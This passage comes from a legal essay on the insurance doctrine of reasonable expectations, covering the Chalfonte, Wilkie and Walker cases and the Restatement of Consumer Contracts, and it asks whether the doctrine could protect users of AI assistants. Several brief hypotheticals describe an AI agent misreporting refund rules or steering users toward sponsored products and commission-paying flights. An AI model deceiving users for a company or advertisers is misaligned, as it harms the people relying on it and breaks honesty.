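Schwarcz cites the *Chalfonte* case of 2012 for Florida's rejection of the doctrine, but Florida's Supreme Court had already declined to adopt it in 1998, saying that it "can only lead to uncertainty and unnecessary litigation". The court repeated that view in *Chalfonte*, where a condominium association in Boca Raton had sued its insurer, QBE, over the slow handling of its claim for damage from Hurricane Wilma. The association relied on the duty of good faith that Florida law reads into every contract, which protects the parties' reasonable expectations. The court held that policyholders could sue for bad faith only under a state statute, partly because a claim based on expectations did not fit with its earlier refusal to adopt the doctrine. The Eleventh Circuit's *Chalfonte Condominium Apartment Association, Inc. v. QBE Insurance Corporation* (2012) reprints the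 opinion.

The same opinion dealt with a Florida statute that required insurers to announce a separate hurricane deductible on the face of the policy, in bold type of at least 18 points. QBE had used 16.2-point type and written "windstorm" instead of "hurricane". Because the legislature had set no penalty for breaking the rule, the court let the deductible stand, which cost the association $1,605,653. A legislature that wanted AI companies to show users a warning at sign-up would have to specify the consequences of not doing so.

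Florida courts have continued to reject the doctrine. Florida Construction Legal Updates' *Doctrine of Reasonable Expectations Does Not Apply to Insurance Policies* reports that a state appeal court did so again in 2025.

Michigan's *Wilkie* case began with a 1996 car crash in which Stephen Ward crossed the centre line and hit Janna Frank's car, killing himself and her passenger, Paul Wilkie. Ward's insurance provided $50,000, which Frank and Wilkie's estate split. Wilkie's mother had a policy with Auto-Owners that covered accidents with underinsured drivers, up to $100,000 a person. Auto-Owners subtracted Ward's whole $50,000 from each person's $100,000 limit and said it owed each of them $50,000. Frank and the estate argued that it should subtract only the $25,000 each had received, leaving $75,000 each.

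Two lower courts agreed with the plaintiffs. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed, because the policy let Auto-Owners subtract the total insurance available to the other driver, and the company's liability did not rise with the number of people injured. That was enough to decide the case, but Justice Taylor and three colleagues also reviewed 33 years of Michigan cases on reasonable expectations, found "a confused jumble of ignored precedent", and abolished the doctrine.

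They argue that if the wording is clear, a policyholder cannot reasonably expect anything different. If it is ambiguous, contra proferentem already favours the policyholder, so the doctrine is "just a surrogate" for that rule. The first claim depends on people forming their expectations from the wording, which Keeton denied.

The second half is not quite right either. In a 1986 Minnesota case that Schwarcz describes, the court read contradictory terms in a car policy against the insurer and allowed $25,000 of cover for each vehicle the policyholder's company owned, $1,675,000 in all. That was far more than the policyholder could plausibly have expected, so a rule based on expectations would have produced a smaller award. Cavanagh's dissent pointed to another difference, which is that a judge can use expectations to decide whether wording is ambiguous. That might have helped the *Wilkie* justices,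 since Justice Weaver accepted that expectations cannot override clear terms but thought that these terms were ambiguous.

Michigan's lower courts readily applied the ruling. Three appeal judges, Neff, Saad and Bandstra (2006), rejected a claim by a man who had been riding his own motorcycle, which his policy did not cover. They wrote that whether he had reasonably expected cover was "irrelevant".

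### Arizona's missing words

Arizona had gone further than almost any other state. After the car dealer's case of 1984, its Supreme Court ruled for Tina Gordinier, who had separated from her husband and was then hurt on a friend's uninsured motorcycle. The couple's car policy covered her only while she lived in her husband's household, though the insurer was still charging for two drivers. The 1987 opinion, as PropertyCasualty360 summarizes it, listed four situations in which the court would not enforce a clear standard term:

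- A reasonably intelligent consumer who checked the policy could not understand the term, even though it was not ambiguous.
- The customer had no adequate notice of the term, and it was unusual, unexpected, or took away cover the policy appeared to give.
- Something the insurer did would have made a reasonable customer think the policy covered the loss.
- Something the insurer did led this particular customer reasonably to think so.

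The last two would suit a chatbot user well, because they depend on what the company did rather than how it drafted the contract.

The state's more recent case, *Walker*, concerned a leak from a household appliance in Tucson. Gerald and Ada Walker's policy entitled them to the "actual cash value" of the damage, after a deduction for depreciation, but defined neither term. Auto-Owners, the insurer from the Michigan case, depreciated the cost of labour as well as materials. In the opinion, *Walker v. Auto-Owners Insurance Company*, King (2022) borrows an example to show the difference this makes. Suppose a roof would cost $5,000 in materials and $5,000 in labour to replace, and is halfway through its expected life. The owner would get $7,500 if the insurer depreciated only the materials, and $5,000 if it depreciated both.

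All seven justices sided with the Walkers. They read the ambiguity against Auto-Owners and added that an average customer would not expect a deduction for labour. Schwarcz lists the case among those that limit the doctrine to ambiguous wording, but the justices did not adopt that limit. Because the wording was ambiguous, they did not need to decide whether they could still override a clear term. They didn't overrule either of the older Arizona cases.

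King, however, quoted the first of the four situations from 1987 with an ellipsis in place of the words "although not ambiguous". A later court that wants to abandon the strong form could rely on that shortened version. In *Cravens v. Montano* (2025), the Arizona Supreme Court cited *Walker* on the ordinary meaning of words and repeated that "the terms of the policy must govern". *The Reasonable Expectation Doctrine*, a chapter in an Arizona insurance treatise, still treats unambiguous standard terms as open to challenge. Arizona seems to have moved away from the strong form without formally rejecting it.

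### How many states are left

Published counts of the states that have adopted the doctrine range from two to seventeen, mostly because they cover different versions of it at different dates. Taylor reprinted Henderson's 1990 figures in a footnote to *Wilkie*.

| Date of the count | States | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 10 | Had clearly adopted the doctrine |
| 1990 | 17 | Had adopted some form of it at some time, including the ambiguity form |
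| 1996 | At least 10 | The same ten states |
| 2019 | 2 | Still applied the strong form |
| 2025 | At least 12 | Had formally adopted the doctrine at any time after 1970 |

Henderson's ten states were Alabama, Alaska, Arizona, California, Iowa, Montana, Nebraska, Nevada, New Hampshire and New Jersey. His longer list mixes versions of the doctrine, including Kansas, where the court used expectations only to resolve ambiguities, and Minnesota, where the justices disagreed about the strong form. PropertyCasualty360 warned in 1996 that many courts used the doctrine's name when they were only resolving an ambiguity in the policyholder's favour.

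The figure of two comes from the Restatement of the Law of Liability Insurance, which named Hawaii and Alaska. Hawaii had appeared only on Henderson's longer list. The count also depends on how the strong form is defined, since Iowa's 1987 conditions would still let a court set aside a clear term that was bizarre enough. But the strong form is uncommon by any reasonable count. Schwarcz writes that courts now "virtually never" overturn insurance wording that clearly restricts cover. He has long argued that they should police policies more aggressively, so he had no motive to exaggerate the retreat.

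The decline may also reinforce itself, because judges have few chances to revive an argument they seldom hear. A lawyer for policyholders, who wrote a thesis on the doctrine in 1982, says on the blog Property Insurance Coverage Law that he rarely raises it now because he loses when he does.

*The Expectations Principle as a Regulative Ideal* argues that some states that rejected the doctrine favour consumers in other respects, while some that adopted it favour insurers. Florida is an example of the first group. A year after *Chalfonte*, its Supreme Court read an ambiguous clause on benefit increases in a long-term care policy in the customer's favour. It also refused to let the insurer use its marketing materials to show that the clause had a narrower meaning.

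### What court rulings changed in the policies

Losing in court led insurers to rewrite their policies. In *Narrowing the Frame*, Schwarcz summarizes his 2021 study of how homeowners policies changed over fifty years. He found that insurers began stating their obligations more precisely mainly because courts had read ambiguities against them, and that the revisions often widened coverage.

This is evidence for contra proferentem but little evidence about the strong form, which gives insurers a different incentive. An insurer that loses because its clause was unclear can fix the problem by redrafting it, but one that loses under the strong form has already written clearly. More redrafting won't help unless the insurer also changes what customers expect, for example by having agents explain the exclusion before the sale.

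Clearer wording does not always help the customer, either. Some Auto-Owners homeowners policies include a form that defines depreciation to include labour, but the Walkers' policy did not. Under that form, the owner of the hypothetical roof would have received $2,500 less. Schwarcz thinks state regulators, who review new policy wording, and the agents and brokers who sell the policies help stop insurers from using clearer wording to reduce cover. AI companies face no such checks, so one that lost a case over an unclear disclaimer could publish a clearer and harsher one within days.

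### A partial revival outside insurance

While insurance courts were giving up the strong form, the American Law Institute was adding reasonable expectations to its Restatement of Consumer Contracts, a summary of the law for consumer contracts of every kind. It approved the Restatement in 2022 and published it in 2024. Under section 4(d), courts interpret standard terms "in a manner that effectuates the reasonable expectations of the consumer". They judge those expectations from all the circumstances, including what the business told the customer. The section applies only to terms with more than one reasonable meaning, so it is a version of the ambiguity form.

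Section 4 also includes contra proferentem, but only as a tie-breaker when other evidence of meaning, including the consumer's expectations, does not settle the question. One of the Restatement's examples is a life insurance policy that excludes people "engaged in aviation". Because the phrase could mean flying the plane or merely riding in it, the family of a passenger who died should collect. Schwarcz points out that courts in insurance cases often turn to contra proferentem much earlier. The new Restatement could therefore be a step backwards for insurance customers, but it would give users of AI assistants a rule that courts have seldom applied to ordinary consumer contracts.

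The official comments go further than section 4(d). As Schwarcz reads them, they suggest that consumers' reasonable expectations can sometimes defeat a standard term even when its meaning is plain, particularly if the business created those expectations by its own promises or statements of fact before the sale. The car dealer in Arizona argued something close to this, and it is the part of the Restatement that would matter most to someone who relied on an AI company's advertising. But the comments only explain the rule, and a court could adopt section 4(d) without adopting them.

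Section 4(d) also has little support in earlier cases. The law professor Hoffman, in *Consumers' Unreasonable Textual Expectations*, traces it to a comment on section 211 of the older Restatement, which he calls a notoriously unsuccessful provision that survived mostly as a minority rule for insurance. The drafters of the new Restatement cited ten cases in support of section 4(d). By Hoffman's count, only four concerned interpretation, and three of those were about insurance. He defends the drafters because courts have said very little about how to interpret other mass-market contracts. He also describes the section as part of a bargain, in which consumers got more protective rules of interpretation and businesses got a rule that their terms bind anyone who has had reasonable notice of them. AI companies could probably use the notice rule straight away.

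Hoffman worried in 2025 that section 4(d) would become a dead letter, as section 211 largely had, and he still treated its adoption by courts as uncertain. No court appears to have based a decision on section 4(d) since.

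## The critics' arguments, and which of them apply to AI

Helveston argues in *Judicial Deregulation of Consumer Markets* that American consumers gained rights rapidly in the middle and later twentieth century and have lost ground since 2000, partly because an anti-consumer outlook spread among judges. If so, some of the courts' retreat from reasonable expectations would have happened whatever the doctrine's merits. But some of the doctrine's critics want courts to protect consumers, so hostility to consumers can't explain their objections.

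One critic, Schwarcz, argued in *A products liability theory for the judicial regulation of insurance policies* (2007) that courts should refuse to enforce some unfair insurance terms, but that customers' expectations are the wrong test. The paper begins with Senator Trent Lott of Mississippi, whose house was destroyed by Hurricane Katrina. His insurer refused to pay because the policy excluded flood damage. Lott sued, saying that he had reasonably expected cover. He had bought a "Hurricane Deductible Endorsement", his agent had implicitly encouraged the belief that it covered all hurricane damage, and the company advertised itself as a good neighbour. He also argued that most people would expect hurricane insurance to cover the flooding that comes with a hurricane. Thousands of other Gulf Coast homeowners made similar arguments in court.

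### Rulings that nobody can predict

In 1986 the law professor Mark Rahdert, whose scheme Justice Durham wanted Utah to adopt, criticized Keeton's rule for giving judges no guidance on how to weigh an advertising slogan or an agent's hints against a clear exclusion. Swisher (1991), in *Judicial Rationales in Insurance Law*, quotes this criticism, along with a Pennsylvania judge's objection in a 1978 dissent that courts were "somehow divining" what policyholders expected. *A Reasonable Approach to the Doctrine of Reasonable Expectations* (1980) proposed that judges look only at the contract's wording and the surrounding circumstances. Under that approach, Lott could still have relied on his agent's conduct, though perhaps not on the beliefs of the general public.

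Swisher traces the unpredictability to two kinds of judge. Those he calls formalists apply the contract's wording and the precedents, while functionalists ask which result would be socially desirable. In his example, someone applies for life insurance, pays the first premium, and dies before the company issues the policy. His receipt covers him only if the company would have found him an acceptable risk. Most courts apply the receipt as written. A minority call it ambiguous, although it isn't, and treat it as temporary insurance. Whether the applicant's widow is paid can therefore depend on which judge she gets, and Swisher concludes that knowing insurance law is not enough to predict the result.

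His example also suggests a reply. The judges in the minority got their result by inventing an ambiguity, which they could do without Keeton's rule, so abolishing the rule would not remove that kind of uncertainty. In his 1998 essay *The Expectations Principle as a Regulative Ideal*, the law professor Kenneth Abraham described a tension between insurers, who need to know what they will owe, and policyholders, who know little about what they have bought. He thought the tension healthy and doubted that the law would ever fully resolve it. Swisher lists Abraham and Rahdert among four commentators who would keep the doctrine but give it clearer rules. Nobody has settled what those rules should be. Fischer (1998) expressed a similar uncertainty in his title, *The Doctrine of Reasonable Expectations Is Indispensable, If We Only Knew What For?*

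AI developers need this kind of predictability less than insurers do. An insurer sets its price by estimating how often it will have to pay, so a ruling that changes what it owes makes the price wrong. OpenAI, by contrast, charges a subscriber the same $20 a month whether she uses it to buy plane tickets or write poems.

On the other hand, judges would have less to guide them. People have known what a burglar is for centuries, but software that buys plane tickets is new, and what people expect of it may change with each release. Hoffman notes that cases interpreting standard contracts are rare outside insurance, so there are few precedents. Users' expectations are also hard to measure.

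How serious this is depends on what the baseline covers. A court would largely be guessing if it had to decide how accurate a subscriber may expect an assistant's summary of her lease to be. It would have to guess much less about whether she may expect the company not to set up the assistant to deceive her.

### Sympathy for the person who lost

A second worry is that judges and juries will side with whoever has suffered. Abraham wrote in *Judge-Made Law and Judge-Made Insurance* (1981) that courts consistently favoured policyholders and often seemed to hunt for an ambiguity that would let them do so. An observer could easily conclude that judges had an unprincipled preference for the policyholder over a company with deep pockets. But Abraham thought that judges were beginning to give proper reasons, and that many of the decisions rested on the principle of honouring reasonable expectations.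 Keeton also hoped judges would give proper reasons. He warned that fictional ambiguities gave an impression of "unprincipled judicial prejudice against insurers", and his rule let judges say openly why they were overriding a clause.

In *A Critique of the Reasonable Expectations Doctrine* (1989), Ware saw the doctrine as one of the methods courts used to tilt disputes towards the insured, and argued that courts should abandon it.

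Schwarcz's 2025 essay explains how the bias might work. The policyholder has usually had a serious and unforeseen loss, and the defendant is a large company that exists to pay for such losses. Judges can ignore those facts when they only have to interpret a phrase, but will find that harder if they must decide whether a term was reasonable. Schwarcz cites disputes over whether a treatment was "medically necessary", which patients often won because the phrase is so broad. Utah's court ruled against the mother of a scalded toddler, which is some evidence that judges can resist sympathy, although that court had refused the discretion that worries Schwarcz.

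An AI developer, unlike an insurer, is not in the business of paying for losses, so that source of sympathy would be missing. Hindsight might be a bigger problem. The subscriber's lawyer would show the judge a transcript with one false sentence about a refund highlighted. The judge would not see the many thousands of accurate answers the same model gave that day, or how hard it would have been to prevent the false one without making some of the others worse. Juries would often have no say, though. Newman and Sawicki found that 39.5% of AI tools require users to waive a jury trial, and that more than half include arbitration clauses.

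### Who would pay

If courts had read flood cover into every hurricane policy, Gulf Coast insurers would have had to charge for it from then on, even to customers who would rather have taken the risk. Schwarcz thinks giving judges broad discretion leads to more lawsuits and higher premiums for everyone. *A Principled Approach To Insurance Law* (2015), by a Yale professor of law and economics, similarly argues that proposals for the Restatement of liability insurance might help some policyholders at first but would harm policyholders in general in the long run. An insurers' trade association hosts the paper, but that is no reason to dismiss it, because the mechanism is simple.

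The best reply is that the lower premium was misleading. If nearly everyone who bought the policy thought it covered hurricane floods, they were comparing its price with the prices of better policies. An insurer that doesn't want to cover floods can say so clearly at the sale and keep its price down. The reply is weaker for people who would have understood the exclusion and preferred the cheaper policy, and they lose something under the strong form.

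Customers of an AI company don't share risks as policyholders do. *The Purposes of Insurance Law Revisited* (Feinman, 2026) describes a tension between seeing insurance as a contract between a customer and a company and seeing it as a community that shares its members' risks. On the second view, a payment that the policy did not promise comes out of other policyholders' premiums. If OpenAI had to refund the $900 ticket, the money would come from its general revenue.

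Free users make this objection stronger, however. Suppose a developer has 100 million users, of whom 5 million pay, and a baseline costs it $50 million a year in claims, or 50 cents per user. The company can pass that cost on only to subscribers, who would each pay $10 a year, mostly to protect other people. It could instead limit the free version or sell more advertising, but advertising gives it a reason to favour advertisers over users, and the baseline is supposed to prevent that.

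#### One update and a million claims

An insurer depends on its customers' losses being mostly independent. Suppose it covers 10,000 houses, each worth $200,000 and each with a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. It should expect about 100 fires, costing $20 million, and in 95 years out of 100 the number will be between about 80 and 120. Now suppose instead that there are no fires but a 1% chance each year that a court will reinterpret the policy so that the insurer owes every customer the full value of the house. The expected cost is still $20 million, but in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other it owes $2 billion and probably fails. Schwarcz makes this point about contra proferentem, under which one ruling on unclear wording can create correlated risks across millions of policies. The point applies at least as much to the strong form.

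The problem is greater for an AI developer because its users share the same few models as well as the same terms, so their losses can have a single cause. If an update led an agent to misreport fare rules to a million subscribers, and each lost $900, the company would owe $900 million without a cap. OpenAI's cap on damages would reduce that to at most $240 million if they were all on the $20 plan. This is a reasonable argument for some cap, though it doesn't justify one that low.

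But developers have much more control over their losses than insurers do. An insurer can't stop hurricanes, so making it pay for them doesn't make them rarer. A developer can test an update before release, watch for complaints and withdraw it, and would have more reason to do all three if it had to pay for any harm the update caused.

That control is incomplete, because no developer can yet guarantee that its model will never mislead anyone. A rule that made developers pay for every false statement would therefore be compulsory insurance against error, with problems such as moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Users might stop checking tickets, for example. A narrower rule, covering deception that the developer built in or knowingly left in place, would cost little to a developer that had done neither.

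### Clearer and harsher terms

Companies that lose in court can rewrite their contracts. Schwarcz's 2025 essay explains why insurers are reluctant to do so. In nearly every state, they must submit changes to consumer policies to a regulator and usually wait for approval. They must then notify policyholders, often by post, which may prompt people who would have renewed automatically to look at competitors. Insurers value these long-standing customers, partly because they put up with price rises.

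None of this holds back an AI company. Its terms may not be able to get much harsher, since 58.1% of the tools that Newman and Sawicki studied already combine a negligence waiver, a warranty exclusion and a merger clause, but one gap remains. Loyal Agents (2026), a project that proposes duties of loyalty for AI agents, compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of April 2026. None of the four contained an express duty of loyalty to the user or an express denial that the company is the user's agent or fiduciary. The business terms of OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, do contain such a denial. If a court relied on the lack of a denial in the consumer terms to find that a company owed its users loyalty, the company could quickly add one.

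That would probably be enough under the ambiguity form, though not under the strong form.

Since even an unenforceable clause can discourage complaints, Newman and Sawicki suggest penalizing firms that use one-sided terms, especially firms that combine several. Courts applying Keeton's rule cannot impose such penalties, so legislatures or regulators would have to act.

### Regulators, agents and competition

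The judges Swisher calls formalists don't deny that some insurance policies are unfair, but they think the state insurance commissioner should deal with them. In 1973 Wisconsin's Supreme Court refused to extend a life insurance receipt because the legislature had given the commissioner, not judges, the power to approve policies. In 1978 Illinois's Supreme Court took a softer line, saying that such approval deserved great weight but did not bind the courts.

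Schwarcz adds that regulators know more about insurance markets than judges do and often answer more directly to voters. But a judge usually can't tell whether the regulator considered the disputed clause or approved it along with many others. Schwarcz called state regulation of policy terms inherently and practically limited in 2007, but in 2025 he allowed that courts might reasonably presume it works.

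With AI terms, a court has no regulator's approval to defer to. The critics' remaining argument is about the separation of powers, which Justice Zimmerman relied on in Utah. A formalist would say that if legislators have not set up a commissioner for chatbots, judges should not take on that role. But a court also makes a choice when it enforces a disclaimer nobody read, because it puts the power of the state behind wording that no public body has examined. The formalist argument is a better reason for judges to be cautious about what they add to a contract than to enforce everything in it.

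Insurance customers can also ask agents and brokers, most of whom need a licence, what a policy covers. An AI company's nearest equivalent is the assistant itself. It can explain its maker's terms at any hour, often well, but those terms include a warning that its answers may be wrong, and a user who doubts its honesty can hardly settle the question by asking it.

A more general objection is to Keeton's starting point, that customers need special protection when they can't negotiate a standard contract. Schwarcz conceded in 2007 that contract scholars had largely debunked this. Where market forces work well enough, firms have reason to write efficient terms even if customers neither negotiate nor read them. He answered that insurance buyers tend to know little about the details of their policies and to ignore terms that don't stand out, so insurers may gain by writing bad terms. The evidence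 from software shoppers suggests that this applies to AI users too.

Competition may have more influence on how assistants behave than on what their terms say. If an assistant lies often enough for people to notice, customers will leave. But they can't react to a deception they never discover. A traveller whose agent picks a flight that costs $40 more, because the airline pays a commission, will probably just think that flights are expensive.

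A critic can still say that nobody has to use a chatbot, whereas American drivers generally have to buy car insurance and mortgage lenders require home insurance. French (2017) even argues that insurance policies are not contracts, and gives weight to society's interests in how courts interpret them. That argument is harder to make about a service people can decline, although it will get easier if employers and public offices start routing people through AI assistants.

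### Cover that nobody bought

Schwarcz's 2025 essay gives a subtler reason for judges to leave insurance policies alone. A clause that sends disputes to arbitration, or lets a company share private data, takes away something people arguably had before they signed. An insurance exclusion doesn't, because nobody has a right to be compensated by an insurer except by buying cover. To judge whether an exclusion is unfair, a court has to know what the customer bought, and that depends partly on the exclusion itself. Schwarcz thinks this helps explain why unconscionability is so rare in insurance law. The Restatement of Consumer Contracts cites about 55 unconscionability cases, and only one seems to involve insurance.

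Lott would reply that he thought he had bought flood cover, and that the insurer gave him reason to think so. Keeton's rule is a way of deciding what was sold when the policy and the sales pitch conflict. That answers Schwarcz's point for customers whom the insurer misled, but does little for someone who simply hoped for more cover.

For AI, the objection applies to only some expectations. As with insurance cover, users are entitled to as much accuracy, speed and availability as the company has agreed to provide, and a free user has little ground for complaint if the free model is worse. Honesty is different, because people don't have to buy the right not to be deceived. If a stranger lies to someone to make her rely on the lie, and she loses money by doing so, she can sue him for fraud even if they never had a contract. A clause allowing an assistant to deceive its users would therefore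 take away a right they already have, as an arbitration clause does. This is true for free users as well as subscribers.

There are two gaps in that right. First, Newman and Sawicki report that American courts enforce terms that exclude warranties and representations even against claims of negligent misrepresentation and, increasingly, of intentional fraud. Their source on fraud is a 2009 business law journal article about the written limits of deals, and courts might well treat a deal negotiated between two companies differently from terms that a consumer clicked through. Second, fraud requires someone who knew the statement was false or didn't care. If OpenAI instructed its agent to call every fare refundable, the company would be lying. If the agent produced the sentence on its own and nobody at the company knew, there may be no one to hold liable under ordinary fraud law.

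### Removing a term does not create a duty

Section 211(3) of the Restatement removes terms without supplying new ones, and that same limit is the hardest problem in applying Keeton's rule to AI. Keeton aimed his rule at "qualifications and exceptions from coverage", a phrase Park quotes. When a judge removes an exception, the insurer's promise to pay remains, with its limits already stated, so the judge doesn't have to write a new obligation.

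AI terms contain hardly any promise to uncover, so the result of striking out a clause depends on what the clause was blocking.

| Clause that a court strikes out | What the customer is left with |
|---|---|
| Definition requiring marks on the outside of the building (insurance) | The insurer's promise to pay for burglaries |
| Waiver of negligence claims (AI) | A negligence claim, if the law allows one for a purely financial loss, which it often does not |
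| "As is" clause (AI) | Implied warranties, if the court applies the rules for goods to a chatbot |
| Merger clause (AI) | The chance to rely on earlier promises, if the company made any |
| Cap on damages (AI) | Full compensation on any claim she can prove |
| Warning that outputs may be inaccurate (AI) | Nothing new |

Most of the AI clauses block some other right, so defeating one helps the user only as far as that right does. A subscriber who defeated all five might still be unable to claim that the agent owed her a truthful account of the fare. She would also have difficulty establishing that duty under the general law on quality. Pandit and colleagues point out that consumer protection laws still rely on a service's terms to establish what quality customers can expect, which gives her little help when the terms promise none. AIAL, discussing the same study, adds that current practices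 make it unrealistic for consumers to form expectations from the terms at all.

A baseline therefore needs a source outside the contract's wording, and the company's public statements are one candidate. If a developer advertises that its agent reports honestly on what it has bought, or says so in a published behaviour specification, a court could treat the statement as a promise that the merger clause does not cancel. This is close to the insurance cases about brochures. *Artificial Intelligence as a Litigation Multiplier*, the law firm Baker Donelson's guide for businesses, predicts that both sides will use the disclaimers in such a dispute, with customers arguing that the disclaimers contradict the marketing and the provider arguing that they made it unreasonable to rely on the product.

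Public statements are a worse source of duties for another reason, which is that they bind the developers that say the most and not those that say nothing. An insurer has to describe its cover to sell it, but nobody makes an AI company publish a long document about its model's honesty. If courts treated each sentence of that document as a warranty, lawyers would advise the company to publish a shorter one, and outsiders would lose a standard to check the model against. A court could reduce the damage by holding companies only to definite statements about how a product behaves, not to descriptions of what they hope to achieve.

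Judges could instead imply a term, which would apply to every developer regardless of what it had published. Insurance law offers a precedent, though it comes from the duty of good faith and not from Keeton. Good faith limits how far a business can use its discretion under a contract to undermine the consumer's interests, and Schwarcz notes that nearly every state relies on it in part to impose specific duties on insurers when they handle claims. AI developers keep a great deal of discretion. They decide what hidden instructions the model receives and, if the product recommends goods, which ones. Using that discretion against the user looks like the sort of thing good faith forbids. But good faith usually governs how a company carries out its bargain, and a developer would say that it had never agreed to such a limit. Florida's court, which rejected a claim of this type in the Boca Raton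 condominium case, would probably agree.

Schwarcz's alternative to Keeton's rule does not require a promise. He would treat an insurance policy as a product, so an insurer that sold a defective one would have to provide the cover, much as the maker of a faulty ladder must pay for the injuries it causes. By analogy, an assistant built to favour advertisers over its users would be defective, whatever the terms said. Courts would have to extend the law to reach this result, since American product liability generally covers injuries and property damage but not purely financial losses such as the cost of a ticket.

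A statute would be the most direct source of a duty to users, because a legislature can create the duty, forbid companies to disclaim it and set the penalty for breaching it. Proposals to make AI companies fiduciaries of their users would go further.

Expectations would still matter under any of these approaches, but their role would change. Abraham's 1998 essay distinguishes the expectations "doctrine", a minor rule that sometimes overrides clear wording, from the expectations "principle", which he thinks underlies much of the rest of insurance law. The doctrine would do little for the subscriber, but the principle could help a judge who was already implying a term, or a legislator drafting a duty, decide what it should require.

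## How a court could find out what users expect

A judge who wanted users' expectations to shape a duty would first have to establish what those expectations are. This is hard because "reasonably expect" can describe a prediction or a right. If the taxi drivers at an airport overcharge nearly everyone, a regular visitor expects to be overcharged, but she also expects an honest fare in the sense that she has a right to one.

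On the descriptive reading, a court asks what most users in fact expect, and on the normative reading, what they are entitled to expect. The difference hardly mattered in the burglary cases, where both readings favoured the buyer, but it could matter a lot for AI assistants. Many users may suspect that a free chatbot steers them towards sponsored products, but a court could still hold that they are entitled to know when it does.

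### The test in the Restatement

Under comment 5 to section 4 of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts, a court determining consumers' reasonable expectations must look at all the circumstances and consider "the ordinary behavior and perspective of consumers" in that type of transaction. It also considers what the business told its customers, the usual purpose of such a transaction, and whether a given reading would preserve the value of the deal's core terms. Weise (2025) quotes a similar test from section 1, which expressly mentions consumers' expectations and applies wherever the Restatement calls conduct "reasonable."

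Most of that list is descriptive, since consumers' behaviour and the company's statements are matters of fact. But a judge who reads a term so as to preserve the value of the deal is deciding what customers ought to have received, regardless of what they predicted.

The reference to the type of transaction would help AI companies in some cases and users in others. Someone who opens a bank's chatbot sees the bank's name on the screen and presumably expects the chatbot to recommend that bank's accounts. The bank is an operator, a business that builds its own product on a developer's model. Someone who asks ChatGPT where to open an account has much less reason to expect that a bank has paid for the answer.

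Hoffman approves of the comment's empirical aim but complains that it offers no method. He thinks section 4(d) inherits the main fault of the older section 211, which seemed to him to invite "rudderless, faux empirical gap-filling" guided only by judges' own sense of what is right. He also sees some tension between section 211, under which courts treat everyone who signed the same form alike regardless of what each knew, and comment 5, which directs judges to look at particular markets. An AI company would want one answer for all its users, but the more closely a court examines one kind of use, the fewer people its answer covers.

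### The judge's own sense of it

The Iowa and Minnesota judges relied on intuition, and some evidence suggests that this works reasonably well. In an experiment by Martinez, 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers interpreted the disputed words from 180 court cases in which the judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning. Typically, about three-quarters of the participants chose the same reading, and the court had chosen that reading in four cases out of five. Lawyers who had an incentive to guess the majority's reading were correct about as often as the courts.

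A judge can't easily tell whether other people share her view of what users expect. *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2024) describes a 2008 study in which the law professor Lawrence Solan and two colleagues gave judges and laypeople questions about contract interpretation, then asked them how many other people would agree with their answers. Both groups overestimated the number, and judges overestimated agreement even among other judges. This is called the false consensus effect. It suggests that a judge who feels sure that "anyone" would expect an assistant to keep a conversation private may be reporting little more than her own view.

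Many judges also may not use AI assistants the way younger or poorer litigants do, so the evidence on plain meaning probably overstates how well judges would guess what users expect.

### Surveys

Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, propose taking much of the task away from judges. A court would ask a large representative sample what the disputed term means and adopt the meaning that most people chose. Courts have used similar surveys for decades in trademark cases, for example to find out whether shoppers confuse two brands. Ben-Shahar also helped draft the Restatement of Consumer Contracts, so comment 5 would fit this method well, although the comment doesn't mention it.

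Under their rule, a reading wins if it has "a statistically significant and large enough majority", a phrase quoted in Hoffman's 2017 review on the website Jotwell. If no reading wins, the court declares the term ambiguous, and the side that had to prove a particular meaning loses. According to Hoffman, they leave open how large the majority must be. They tried the method on five real disputes, two about insurance, two about employment and one about another consumer contract, and the public's readings contradicted those of the judges.

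The review objects that survey respondents are paid to read the clause, whereas real customers ignore it. The objection is most important for unread terms. It may not matter much if a court wants to know what the words mean, but it's a serious flaw if the court wants to know what customers expected, because a respondent who has just read that the company may share her conversations is unlikely to say that she expects privacy.

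Ayres and Schwartz (2013), in *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, avoided this by asking Facebook users what they thought was in the site's terms, which they had not read. Users were right about many of the provisions but too optimistic about a few. The experiment tested a proposal to make terms that are worse than users expect presumptively unenforceable unless the company gave them special prominence. The proposal is close to Keeton's rule combined with his exception for limitations that an insurer points out at the sale, and the survey shows how a court could apply both without guessing what users expect.

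Surveys also have practical problems. Arbel and Hoffman point out that they are expensive, that few people will study a twenty-page policy for a five-dollar gift card, and that polls suffer when people don't respond. They cite a 2023 estimate that between 33% and 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers recruit participants, used language models to complete a task. Language models might therefore write many of the answers to a survey about what people expect of chatbots. In 2024 Arbel and Hoffman knew of no case in which a court had allowed survey evidence on the meaning of a contract, and a federal appeals court said in 1999 that the public's expectations of an insurance policy were "simply not relevant" to whether it was ambiguous.

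Interviews would give a fuller picture than a questionnaire. Hoffman imagines a lawyer interviewing a large sample of players in a dispute over a gaming platform's terms. He doubts the results would meet the federal standard for expert evidence. Results showing that players expected different things might also defeat a class action, because its members must have a claim in common. A very detailed finding could be worse than a rough one for the subscriber with the $900 ticket.

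### Asking a language model

As a cheaper alternative, Arbel and Hoffman suggest asking a language model what an ordinary reader would think. In October 2023 they gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, part of the burglary definition from the Iowa fertilizer case. They asked it what most policyholders would probably expect "under these terms", and to give percentages. They report that its answer differed from the court majority's, because it predicted that policyholders would expect to have to show some evidence of forced entry.

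The experiment is weaker than that summary suggests. The prompt, as Arbel and Hoffman print it, ends before the requirement that the marks be on the exterior of the building, which was the part the Iowa majority refused to enforce. The majority did not object to requiring evidence of a break-in by an outsider. GPT-4 gave a 90% likelihood that the policy would pay for a "substantiated third-party burglary", which seems close to the majority's view. The words "under these terms" also make the question about someone who has read the definition, but Keeton's rule exists because policyholders don't read their policies.

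Hoffman later tried ChatGPT on a Massachusetts case about reverse mortgages, loans that older homeowners take against the value of their houses. The question was whether borrowers would expect the lender to be able to foreclose under a power that state law provides. He had ChatGPT put the question in 100 different ways and estimate the probability of a yes each time. The estimates ran from 77% to 96%, in line with the court's decision. But ChatGPT wrote the variations as well as the answers, and no borrowers took part, so the narrow range shows only that the model was fairly consistent.

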